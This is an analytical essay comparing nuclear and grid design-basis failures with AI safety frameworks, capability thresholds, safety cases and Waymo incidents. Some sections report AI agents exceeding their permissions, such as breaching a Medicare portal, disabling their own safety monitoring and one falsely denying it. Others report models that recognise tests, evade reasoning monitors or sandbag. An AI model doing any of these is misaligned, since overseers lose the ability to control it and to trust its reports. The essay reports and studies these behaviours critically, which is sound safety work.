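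| Part of the design basis | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|
| Assumed actor | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| Assumed ability | The model can replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists whom the team would otherwise have to recruit for the whole project |
| Baseline | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
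| Severity | Consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse |
| Test | Not fixed in advance |
| Margin | No figure |
| Response required of Anthropic | Apply protections at least as strong as those for the less advanced weapons threshold to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to harm, and give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them |
| Response recommended for the whole industry | Make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause such harm, which would probably require much stronger security against theft |

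Anthropic's threshold defines the actor, baseline and severity quite specifically. The fixed baseline is a particular strength because it keeps the threshold from becoming easier to meet as competing models improve. The test and the margin are much weaker, as Anthropic has no standard way to measure how close a model is to the threshold.

Anthropic explained in 2024 that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and that the most accurate tests change often. The company instead judges risk from tests and other evidence, and publishes its reasoning in regular risk reports. This flexibility is useful while testing methods are still improving, but outsiders have more difficulty telling whether a model passed because it was safe or because the company changed the test.

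The first version of the policy, from 2023, required Anthropic to keep a sixfold buffer, measured by the scale of training, between its models and a threshold. A year later Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its methods. It replaced the figure with informal estimates of how much further training and research would improve a model.

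The uncertainty has since become more important. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the automated research threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Without a reliable margin, a developer may not know a model is close to a threshold until the model has crossed it.

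The two responses in the table also differ in the attackers they address. The threshold is based on a well-funded, expert team. But the minimum in Anthropic's own plan is to cover more kinds of use with protections as strong as those it uses against people with basic technical training. The industry-wide recommendation is stricter, with security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

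### Safety cases for stated conditions

A capability threshold applies to every model a company develops, while a safety case concerns one system in one setting. British nuclear regulators formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a case into four parts:

- **Objectives:** what the developer must show, such as a risk below a stated limit.
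- **Arguments:** why the system meets the objectives.
- **Evidence:** test results and other facts that support the arguments.
- **Scope:** the conditions under which the case holds.

A reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to make a convincing case that it is not. Buhl and colleagues sketch an example of such a case for a model that anyone with a free online account can use. The objective is to keep the probability that the model causes an event killing at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million a year. The developer argues that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event, even if someone tries to make it do so. The case allows for a year of improvements in prompts and in the software around the model, and for a certain amount of extra training. Once improvements exceed these allowances, the case expires and the developer has to write a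 new one.

This is closer to a traditional design basis than a capability threshold is, because it includes a tolerable risk, a margin and stated conditions. But it would be very hard to demonstrate such a low risk. If a developer relied on safeguards instead of the model's lack of ability, the chance of getting past them would have to be below 1 in a million, given the 10 groups and the 1 in 100 chance of decisive help from the earlier example. If testers make *n* independent attempts and all of them fail, they can be 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*, so they would need about 3 million attempts without a success. Even that would not be enough in practice, because real attempts are not independent. Once one attacker shares a jailbreak, everyone else can use it, so it works like a common-cause failure.

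Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional safety cases are difficult to apply to AI because they assume that engineers designed the system to a specification, know how it can fail, and can keep it unchanged after approval. Developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training it. A company that builds a product on another company's model may find that the model has changed without notice, so the system in use is no longer the one that was approved.

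Safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) also object, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, that most AI safety cases argue from tests carried out when a model is ready for release. The argument that an aircraft engine is safe includes test results, but it also rests on the careful decisions engineers made throughout its development. For an AI model, the equivalent evidence would include how the developer chose training data to limit dangerous knowledge, and whether managers considered the risks of a new design before building it.

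The Hamaoka scandal supports this criticism, because the regulator saw only the seismic waves that Chubu Electric had selected. Likewise, a reviewer who sees only a model's final test results could miss that a developer had repeated a test until the model passed. A longer record would give the reviewer more to check, although a developer could still be dishonest.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, even in established industries, although most practitioners consider them effective.

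### Design basis events for AI

Bloomfield and Rushby propose that AI developers borrow the nuclear industry's method more directly. A general-purpose model can meet an unlimited number of situations, so a few illustrative scenarios cannot show that it will handle the rest. Designing for the worst credible event solves this problem for hazards such as aircraft crashes, because a building that can withstand the largest impact also withstands the smaller ones. One analysis therefore covers an unlimited number of events.

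The method works because engineers can rank impacts by force and waves by height. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that it will transfer easily to AI systems, because events vary in many ways and it may be difficult to list enough of them to cover a system's uses. Ranking the events is also a problem, because a model that passes an apparently harder test may still fail an easier one. It might resist a long, skilled attack and then give a dangerous answer to a simple question in an unusual format.

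Design basis events might work better for the service around a model than for the model's answers. A developer could plan for the theft of a model's weights, the loss of its monitoring system, or a faulty update that reaches every customer at once. Engineers can define these events clearly and rehearse their responses without listing every possible prompt.

Developers would still have to decide which events to include. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies made safety commitments that focus on hostile users and catastrophic consequences. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that nobody explained how these cases were selected. They want developers to analyse typical uses as well, because a minor risk can become intolerable when a system repeats it on a vast scale. In a service with a billion conversations a day, a harm that occurs once in a million would occur 1,000 times daily.

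They also distinguish resilience to design basis events (Type 1) from resilience to anything beyond them (Type 2). Engineers can often achieve Type 1 with backup equipment and fault-tolerant systems. Type 2 has to cover threats that people knew about but dismissed, as well as threats that nobody imagined. More varied systems and spare resources can help, but they cost more and may make a system worse at handling ordinary faults.

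The portable pumps at American nuclear plants are an example of Type 2 resilience. For AI, one equivalent is the ability to withdraw a model quickly, whatever went wrong. A developer can do this while customers use the model through the developer's servers, but not after someone has published or stolen the weights. Stronger security against theft therefore also protects the developer's ability to respond to dangers it did not foresee.

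### Who sets the limits, and who can contest them

The companies set their own capability thresholds and decide whether a model has crossed them:

| | Who decides whether the risk is acceptable | Role of outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy | External reviewers publish comments on some risk reports |
| OpenAI | Management, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Outside experts advise, and OpenAI planned for government agencies and selected organisations to test Astra |
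| Google DeepMind | Internal governance bodies | The company involves them where it considers this appropriate |

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* confirms that OpenAI's advisory group makes recommendations but does not have the final say. Anthropic has the most detailed arrangements for disagreement. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can demand an external review and must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the company. An external review is compulsory only if a report omits information important for judging the risk and covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold. Reviewers can publish their objections but cannot block a release.

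The companies can also change the limits. Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. It then separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, arguing publicly that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument is serious, but it means that the safeguards a company promises depend partly on how its competitors behave. If Anthropic relies heavily on comparisons with competitors to justify going ahead, the board and the trust must also approve the decision.

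Some governments now legally require these frameworks but let the companies set most of the thresholds. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they define and assess their thresholds. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Anthropic uses the term more loosely in its policy and covers the legal definition in a separate document. New York adopted a similar law in December 2025.

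The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks to society and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following an accompanying voluntary code of practice, which requires them to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. However, the European Commission can question whether their measures are adequate and, from August 2026, can fine them under the Act.

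These laws have already affected which risks companies cover. In 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework and left it to other company policies. In May 2026 it published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices align with the Californian and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework has a section on harmful manipulation, a risk named in the European code.

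California's law gives outsiders less to contest. The state can penalise a developer that breaks its own published framework, but the law does not set a maximum level of ability or a minimum margin. A company could comply by following a weak framework, just as the owner of a Texas power station could once satisfy ERCOT by following a poor winter plan.

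## How do AI systems fail outside, or inside, their stated limits?

AI systems have already failed both in conditions their developers had planned for and in conditions they had not. Developers also assume that a model behaves the same in tests as in use, which is becoming harder to defend. No AI failure so far comes close to Fukushima Daiichi or the Texas freeze in deaths, displacement or cost. Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own accounts, so it is a better guide to how these systems fail than to how often.

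### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that 130,000 customers were without power at one point. Videos showed several taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

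Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. Its cars treat them as four-way stops, and they passed through more than 7,000 that day. But the cars sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm their choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that these requests spiked and piled up, and that slow replies added to the congestion in some places. The company had introduced the checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages.

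A queue like this can work well and then fail abruptly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. At 35 requests a minute, cars wait only briefly. At 50, the queue grows by 10 every minute, so after an hour 600 requests are waiting and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach the front. Operators who had only seen outages that produce 35 requests a minute would have no warning of this cliff edge.

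Waymo had prepared for outages, but not for one this large. The outage also revealed an omitted dependence between cars, because one car's progress through a dark junction could depend on how many others needed help at that moment. Bloomfield and Rushby warn against drawing a system's boundary around the equipment alone, and here the people answering the cars' requests were part of the system. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some stalled taxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

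Waymo paused the service, had its cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began updating the cars with information about regional outages so they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. This should reduce the load on the staff, but presumably cars will also cross some junctions without a check that Waymo once thought prudent.

Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that Waymo suspended its Atlanta service after flash flooding held up a handful of cars and left another needing recovery.

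### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's problems with freeway construction are harder to classify, because its cars should never drive in a closed lane, but they are also supposed to detect the closure. Waymo described the first incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

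| Date in 2026 | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software by 29 June |
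| 5 November | Three cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco | California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November |
| 6 November | One car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 | The state cited this incident in the same ban |

Waymo attributed the May incidents to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The update addressed both faults and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. According to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026), customers could take freeway rides again from 29 July, first in Phoenix.

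The November closure came a little over three months later. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" because the company's cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports the department as saying that the latest entry happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

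Waymo replied that the construction incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also stopped driving on freeways outside California while it reviewed its performance. The company had used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 19 November it filed two more recalls, which cover all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo did not yet have a remedy.

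Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo blamed unusual circumstances. The particular arrangement of cones and signs may have been new to the software, but Waymo had said in May that its cars went through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, so it clearly expected them to handle construction. By November it had also recalled its cars once for the same problem. Another entry into closed lanes after that looks more like a failure inside the stated limits than an event beyond them.

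These figures are not enough to calculate a failure rate for freeway closures, because Waymo has not published the number of closures its cars passed correctly. At 10,000 zones a day, the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May would include 380,000 zones, and the 13 entries in the recall report would be about 1 in 29,000. The rate for freeway closures was probably much higher, because many of those zones were probably on city streets, Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the period, and its report mentions "other events" that it does not list.

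The incident with the highway patrol suggests another gap in the summer update. The update also improved how cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone, so that part would not have applied on 6 November if there was no construction nearby. Before it lifts the ban, California now wants evidence that the cars can respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, which is a broader test than showing that the last fault is gone.

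### What Waymo's crash record covers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were involved in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82 percent fewer, or 841 fewer crashes over the total distance. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95 percent less frequent. The crash counts come from reports that federal rules require, and other researchers can download the data.

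These results are impressive, but they cover only surface streets, because Waymo did not have enough freeway miles for a comparison. They are not evidence that the cars are safe on freeways. The cities in the data also get no appreciable snow, and the cars have not yet driven far enough for a separate estimate of deaths. Waymo treats the record as a check made after release, and relies on a safety case to decide beforehand whether a version of the system is safe enough.

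An average per mile also gives little warning of failures that affect many cars at once. Twelve of the 13 entries in the recall report happened on two days. If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may well read it correctly, but cars with the same software are likely to repeat the mistake. This makes the software a common cause of failure across the fleet.

The ban's effect on road safety in California depends on who drives those trips instead. If passengers switch to human drivers, they may face a higher risk of ordinary crashes, while construction workers face a lower risk from driverless cars. Nobody can say which effect is larger without comparing driverless cars and human drivers on freeways. The state can still reasonably put the burden of proof on the company, since the same fault came back after a recall.

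### Failures in ordinary use

Some failures happen in ordinary conditions. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether a Waymo software update had failed to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. The inquiry covers nearly 3,000 vehicles, and most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update. Stopped school buses are a routine hazard in American cities, so if the investigators confirm that the update did not work, this will be a clear case of failure inside the stated limits, like the Texas power stations that froze at temperatures their owners had said they could withstand.

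AI agents are models that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser. The closest thing they have to a stated limit is often a set of permissions that determines which accounts, files and websites they may use. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed a series of cases in which its agents had gone beyond what they were allowed or expected to do.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes an incident that outsiders made public. Researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the incident.

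OpenAI had acted differently after an earlier incident, which affected its own security and that of others, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It disclosed that incident the day after it began investigating with Hugging Face. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had long treated misalignment, where a model acts against the intentions of its developers or users, largely as a research question, but had started to see new kinds of real-world impact in 2026.

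In September, OpenAI published six incident reports, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It was also introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Four more reports followed in October, on incidents involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these incidents critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The total had reached 19 incidents, most of them from May or June.

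In one incident, an agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data in June. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an article in Information Age. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

Later in October, OpenAI described two cases that bear more directly on its safeguards. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one had then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence, in which the agents tried too hard to finish their tasks, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

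Persistence could explain why an agent removed an obstacle, but it explains the false denial less convincingly. The motive also matters less than the result, because monitoring that an agent can switch off offers little protection against any fault in the agent. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly criticize the safety frameworks they examined because developers mostly respond to weaknesses by adjusting the model itself, which the pair compare to a fox guarding the henhouse. They prefer a separate guard that engineers can independently show to be reliable.

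The nineteen published cases do not give a failure rate, because OpenAI has not said how many tasks its agents performed under similar conditions. The count also depends on what the company detects. If it takes months to find serious incidents, a low count for a recent month may only mean that it has not found them yet.

### Models that recognise tests

When developers use test results to predict how an AI model will behave with customers, they assume that it behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, as a valve does. Much safety testing relies on this assumption without stating it. If the model can recognise a test and behaves better because of it, the prediction fails, even if every test was accurate.

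Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured the first part of this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Those models are now old. The experiment also asked them directly, so it does not show that a model considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer.

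In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from its user. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests.

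The issue returned with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. The system card, the safety report published with the model, records more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks.

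These results are difficult to interpret together. Let *b* be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it does not suspect a test, and *q* the share of tests it recognises. If it always behaves well in the tests it recognises, the rate that testers measure is

*m* = *b* × (1 − *q*)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, but recognises 90 percent of tests and behaves well in those. Testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1 in 10,000. If its successor has the same underlying behaviour but recognises 99 percent of tests, they will measure 1 in 100,000, an apparent tenfold improvement.

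Nobody has shown that this happened with GPT-6.2 Astra. The model may simply behave better, and the formula assumes the worst about the tests the model recognises. The formula also assumes that a model never mistakes real work for a test. A model that often did so would behave well in real use too, which would narrow the gap between the two rates.

Written reasoning is also an imperfect measure of whether a model recognises a test. The model might recognise one without writing this down, or write that a task looks artificial and then act as it would have anyway. The finding about monitors makes the first possibility harder to rule out, because researchers often rely on written reasoning to find out what a model has noticed.

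Incidents from real use avoid some of these difficulties. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), which excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, includes 24 incidents from public documents. Its compilers believe most of these happened in real use, but warn that the public descriptions often contain very little detail. Of the 24, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. This split probably reflects what each company publishes more than whose agents are safer.

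### Why a passed test may not warn of a jump

A test measures only the model being tested, even if the model cannot recognise the test. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It had already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as reaching its threshold for less advanced weapons. Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement about Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

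In a simple model of a long project, steady progress can produce a sudden change. The project has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds independently with the same probability.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A developer who tests only whole 20-step projects would see a model fail almost every time if it completes each step with 80 percent reliability. If the next model reaches 95 percent per step, it will succeed in more than a third of its attempts. Fixing a single weak step can change the result even more. A model with 99 percent reliability on 19 steps and 1 percent on the other completes the project less than 1 percent of the time. Raising the weak step to 99 percent increases that figure to 82 percent.

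Testing the steps separately would give earlier warning of such jumps, which weakens the claim that they are unpredictable. But the testers need to know which steps matter and how well a model must perform each one. That is hardest for a new kind of weapon, because there is no completed project from which to learn the steps. People can also do the steps that a model does badly, so a skilled team might benefit from the model well before it could do all the work alone.

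A model's abilities may also grow after the tests because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, they depend on the prompts, tools and other software used with the model. A developer can allow for this by testing with the best tools available, but can't test with tools that don't exist yet.

More realistic tests take time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial is better evidence about practical help than a written exam, but it tested novices, while Anthropic's higher threshold concerns teams with expert members. It also used models from mid-2025, and its results were published in February 2026, nine months before Anthropic had to judge Mythos 5.2.

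## How far does the comparison between power systems and AI hold?

The two power disasters suggest an argument about AI:

1. Competent organisations analysed the safety of their systems, and the systems passed.
2. The analyses depended on a worst case that the organisations had chosen.
3. The chosen worst case was too mild, and people had disputed it beforehand.
4. So when an AI system passes a safety analysis, the result is weak evidence about conditions the analysis did not include.

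The conclusion is sound, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the disasters. Fukushima and Texas better support a separate claim, that organisations often misjudge which conditions to include.

### Testing the premises

The first premise fits TEPCO better than ERCOT. TEPCO used its profession's standard method, which specialists abroad respected, and adapted the plant to the result. ERCOT's winter assessment was a forecast, and its worst published scenario already left reserves below the emergency threshold.

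The organisations' competence is also open to question. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research which found that Japan's nuclear governance before the accident encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart et al., 2026) argues that people knew about the hazards before disasters such as Fukushima and Chernobyl, but that social, political and economic pressures kept organisations from acting. If so, the lesson is more about organisations under pressure than about the limits of analysis. It applies to AI developers too, because they judge their own products while racing their competitors.

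The second premise is true of the tsunami height, but Texas had no single worst case, and most of the units that froze did so at temperatures they were supposed to withstand. Even a nuclear reactor failed this way. According to GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), a report by the US Congress's auditors, a reactor at the South Texas plant shut down automatically on 15 February 2021 after a 5-foot section of uninsulated water line froze. The owner had not followed its own freezing-weather plan. The shutdown was safe, but the grid lost the reactor's output on the worst day of the emergency. Passing a safety analysis can therefore be weak evidence of safety even under conditions the analysis included.

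On the third premise, the chosen limits were clearly too mild. Earlier objections to them mean less than they seem to, because residents and campaigners have disputed many of Japan's nuclear design bases. Court rulings on these disputes don't settle whether a design basis is high enough either. In May 2014 a district court ruled against restarting two reactors at Oi because nobody could scientifically rule out an earthquake stronger than the assumed maximum, as The Japan Times (2014) reported. A high court overturned the ruling four years later, finding that the owner had not underestimated the hazard, according to The Japan Times (2018). Adnkronos' *Court Rejects Injunctions against Mihama, Takahama Nuclear Reactors* (2025) reports that a judge in a similar case called the method for setting the assumed shaking "not unreasonable".

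The kind of dispute matters a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10 percent of design bases are seriously too low, and critics object to 90 percent of those and 60 percent of the sound ones. An objection then raises the probability that a design basis is too low from 10 to only 14 percent. Suppose instead that the owner's own engineers calculate a hazard above the limit, which happens for half of the bad design bases and 5 percent of the sound ones. That raises the probability from 10 to 53 percent. TEPCO had this stronger kind of evidence.

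A passed test is weaker evidence about untested conditions for an AI model than for a wall, and this would be true even if Fukushima had never flooded. A test can be good evidence about conditions it did not include if a theory connects the two. An engineer who understands concrete can load a wall with 5 metres of water and calculate what 6 metres would do. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that AI evaluation lacks theories that would take testers "from something measured to something useful".

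### Are two famous failures enough?

One objection is that Fukushima and the Texas freeze were chosen because they were disasters, so they cannot show how often design bases hold. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and mentions similar worries about single cases and a biased historical record.

The best way to avoid selection bias is to look at groups of plants that were not chosen for their outcomes, such as the four nuclear plants hit by the 2011 tsunami. The tsunami exceeded the design height at two of them and stayed below it at the other two, including Onagawa. But this evidence comes from a single, very extreme event.

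Records of shaking cover more events. Residents in the Oi case said that shaking at Japanese nuclear plants had exceeded the predicted standard five times since 2005, according to Common Dreams (2014). Japan had 17 commercial nuclear sites, so that is about once for every 30 years of operation at a site. A count that started earlier would probably give a lower rate.

The evidence from American plants is stronger because it covers nearly all of them. After Fukushima, the NRC acknowledged that it had never comprehensively re-established the design bases of existing plants and told owners to recalculate their flood hazards. Bloomberg's *U.S. Nuclear Power Plants Weren’t Built for Climate Change* (2019) found that 54 of the 60 or so operating plants faced at least one kind of flood beyond their design. Turkey Point, near Miami, was designed for a storm surge of 16 feet, but the new estimate was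 17.4 to 19.1 feet. At Waterford, near New Orleans, the figures were 23.7 and 31.8 feet. Owners chose many of the assumptions, so the true gaps may be larger.

GAO reports that the owners of only six plants went on to assess more fully how the plant would cope, and that the NRC saw no need to require modifications at any plant. The two accounts are compatible, because a plant can face a larger flood than it was designed for and still have enough margin or backup equipment to survive it.

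Layers of protection can also save a plant when a storm does serious damage. In 2020, winds of up to 130 miles an hour cut off external power to the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa and damaged two cooling towers and the reactor building. The emergency generators worked, and staff started a second pump to cool the spent fuel.

The selection objection therefore refutes the claim that a badly chosen worst case usually ends in disaster. But the argument about AI depends only on the claim that organisations often choose their worst case badly, which the objection does not refute. Plants with a poor design basis have survived partly because of their safety margins, whereas AI developers usually cannot say how large their own margins are.

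Nobody has done a similar survey of AI safety claims. The closest is a small pilot in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), which looked at ten papers on making AI systems behave as intended. None cited an independent check of its central claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite one could be as high as 28 percent, and the pilot does not show how many of the claims would have failed a check.

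### What is different about AI

Engineers can estimate how often tsunamis and cold snaps occur from sand deposits and weather records, but the worst AI hazards have almost no record. Navaie argues that AI developers cannot simply adopt aviation's numerical target for catastrophic failures, because researchers lack data on past failures and a clear list of the ways AI can fail, and because the hazards change over time. This makes it harder to show that AI is safe, but does not necessarily make AI more dangerous. The contrast with power systems is also limited, since estimates of how often a wave like that of 2011 would occur differed more than a thousandfold, while driverless cars already have a long crash record.

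Unlike tsunamis, attackers adapt to defences, and a model might also work against its testers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 paper, lists "sandbagging", in which a model conceals a dangerous ability during a test. These differences make AI less safe and its safety harder to demonstrate. However, developers can hire people to attack a model, whereas plant operators cannot test a plant against a real tsunami.

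Navaie goes further and suggests that an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deception. This is true only if a deceptive model is more likely to pass than an honest one, and even then the effect may be small. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of being deceptive, and deceptive models pass a test 99 percent of the time while honest ones pass 90 percent of the time. A pass raises the chance that the model is deceptive to only about 5.5 percent, so the main problem is that the test gives almost no information about whether the model is deceptive.

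Power stations also last much longer than AI models. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) points out that the decisions about the seawall and generator placement at Fukushima Daiichi came before construction. An AI developer can replace a model within months and can often fix a known fault sooner, which makes AI safer. But the safety evidence goes out of date just as fast because, as Lee and colleagues note, AI systems keep changing after approval.

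A short service life does not by itself reduce the total risk. If a hazard has a 1 percent chance of exceeding the limit each year, a plant running for 40 years has a 33 percent chance of seeing the limit exceeded at least once. An AI model used for six months has only a 0.5 percent chance, but across 80 such models in succession the chance is again 33 percent, unless developers learn something from each one.

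AI's clearest advantage over power systems is that it is easier to test. Nobody could flood Fukushima Daiichi to test it, but a developer can run thousands of simulated attacks on a model overnight and fix what fails. No set of tests can cover every input to a general-purpose model, but Navaie compares this to clinical trials, which make claims about a drug more reliable even though they cannot include every kind of patient. The comparison is fair, except that AI systems also face attackers who look for inputs that the tests missed.

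Fast repairs and cheap tests help most with frequent faults that do limited harm, and much less with a fault that first appears as a catastrophe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* makes the related point that older industries improved gradually by learning from accidents, and that irreversible harm would remove that opportunity. The comparison with power systems is therefore most useful for rare, severe failures, for which AI developers also have the least evidence.

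### What writers on AI take from nuclear regulation

Several writers propose applying the nuclear industry's liability rules to AI. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes that only the developers of the most advanced models should be liable for catastrophic harm, regardless of fault, and that the law should cap their liability and require them to carry insurance. The most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the risk, and insurance premiums would make them pay now for a distant, uncertain loss.

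Insurers also have little data on nuclear catastrophes, so they model possible causes and inspect plants. Trout expects them to do the same for AI. This approach helps when nobody knows how often a hazard occurs, but a model of causes still needs a reasonable list of ways the system can fail, which is one of the things Navaie finds missing.

Nuclear insurance also covers only a small part of the worst losses. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the three layers of the Paris Convention, an international agreement on nuclear liability: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states together. In 2016, Japan's government estimated that cleanup and compensation after Fukushima would cost nearly $200 billion, according to Bloomberg. The three layers total €1.5 billion, less than 1 percent of that estimate.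 For AI, insurers and victims might also disagree about what counts as an incident.

Kierans and colleagues draw a different rule from the nuclear industry, where an operator remains liable for harm caused by outsiders if its security was inadequate. They think AI companies should have similar responsibility when others misuse their models. Critics object that AI is unlike nuclear weapons, and Kierans and colleagues reply that they are comparing it with civilian power stations.

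Hatz lists other criticisms that this does not answer: AI is a general-purpose technology, it is mainly software that is hard to monitor, private companies lead its development, and experts disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that nuclear history can still supply useful concepts and show what will not work for AI. This is a good reason to study the history, but a prediction about AI still needs evidence that the same causes are at work.

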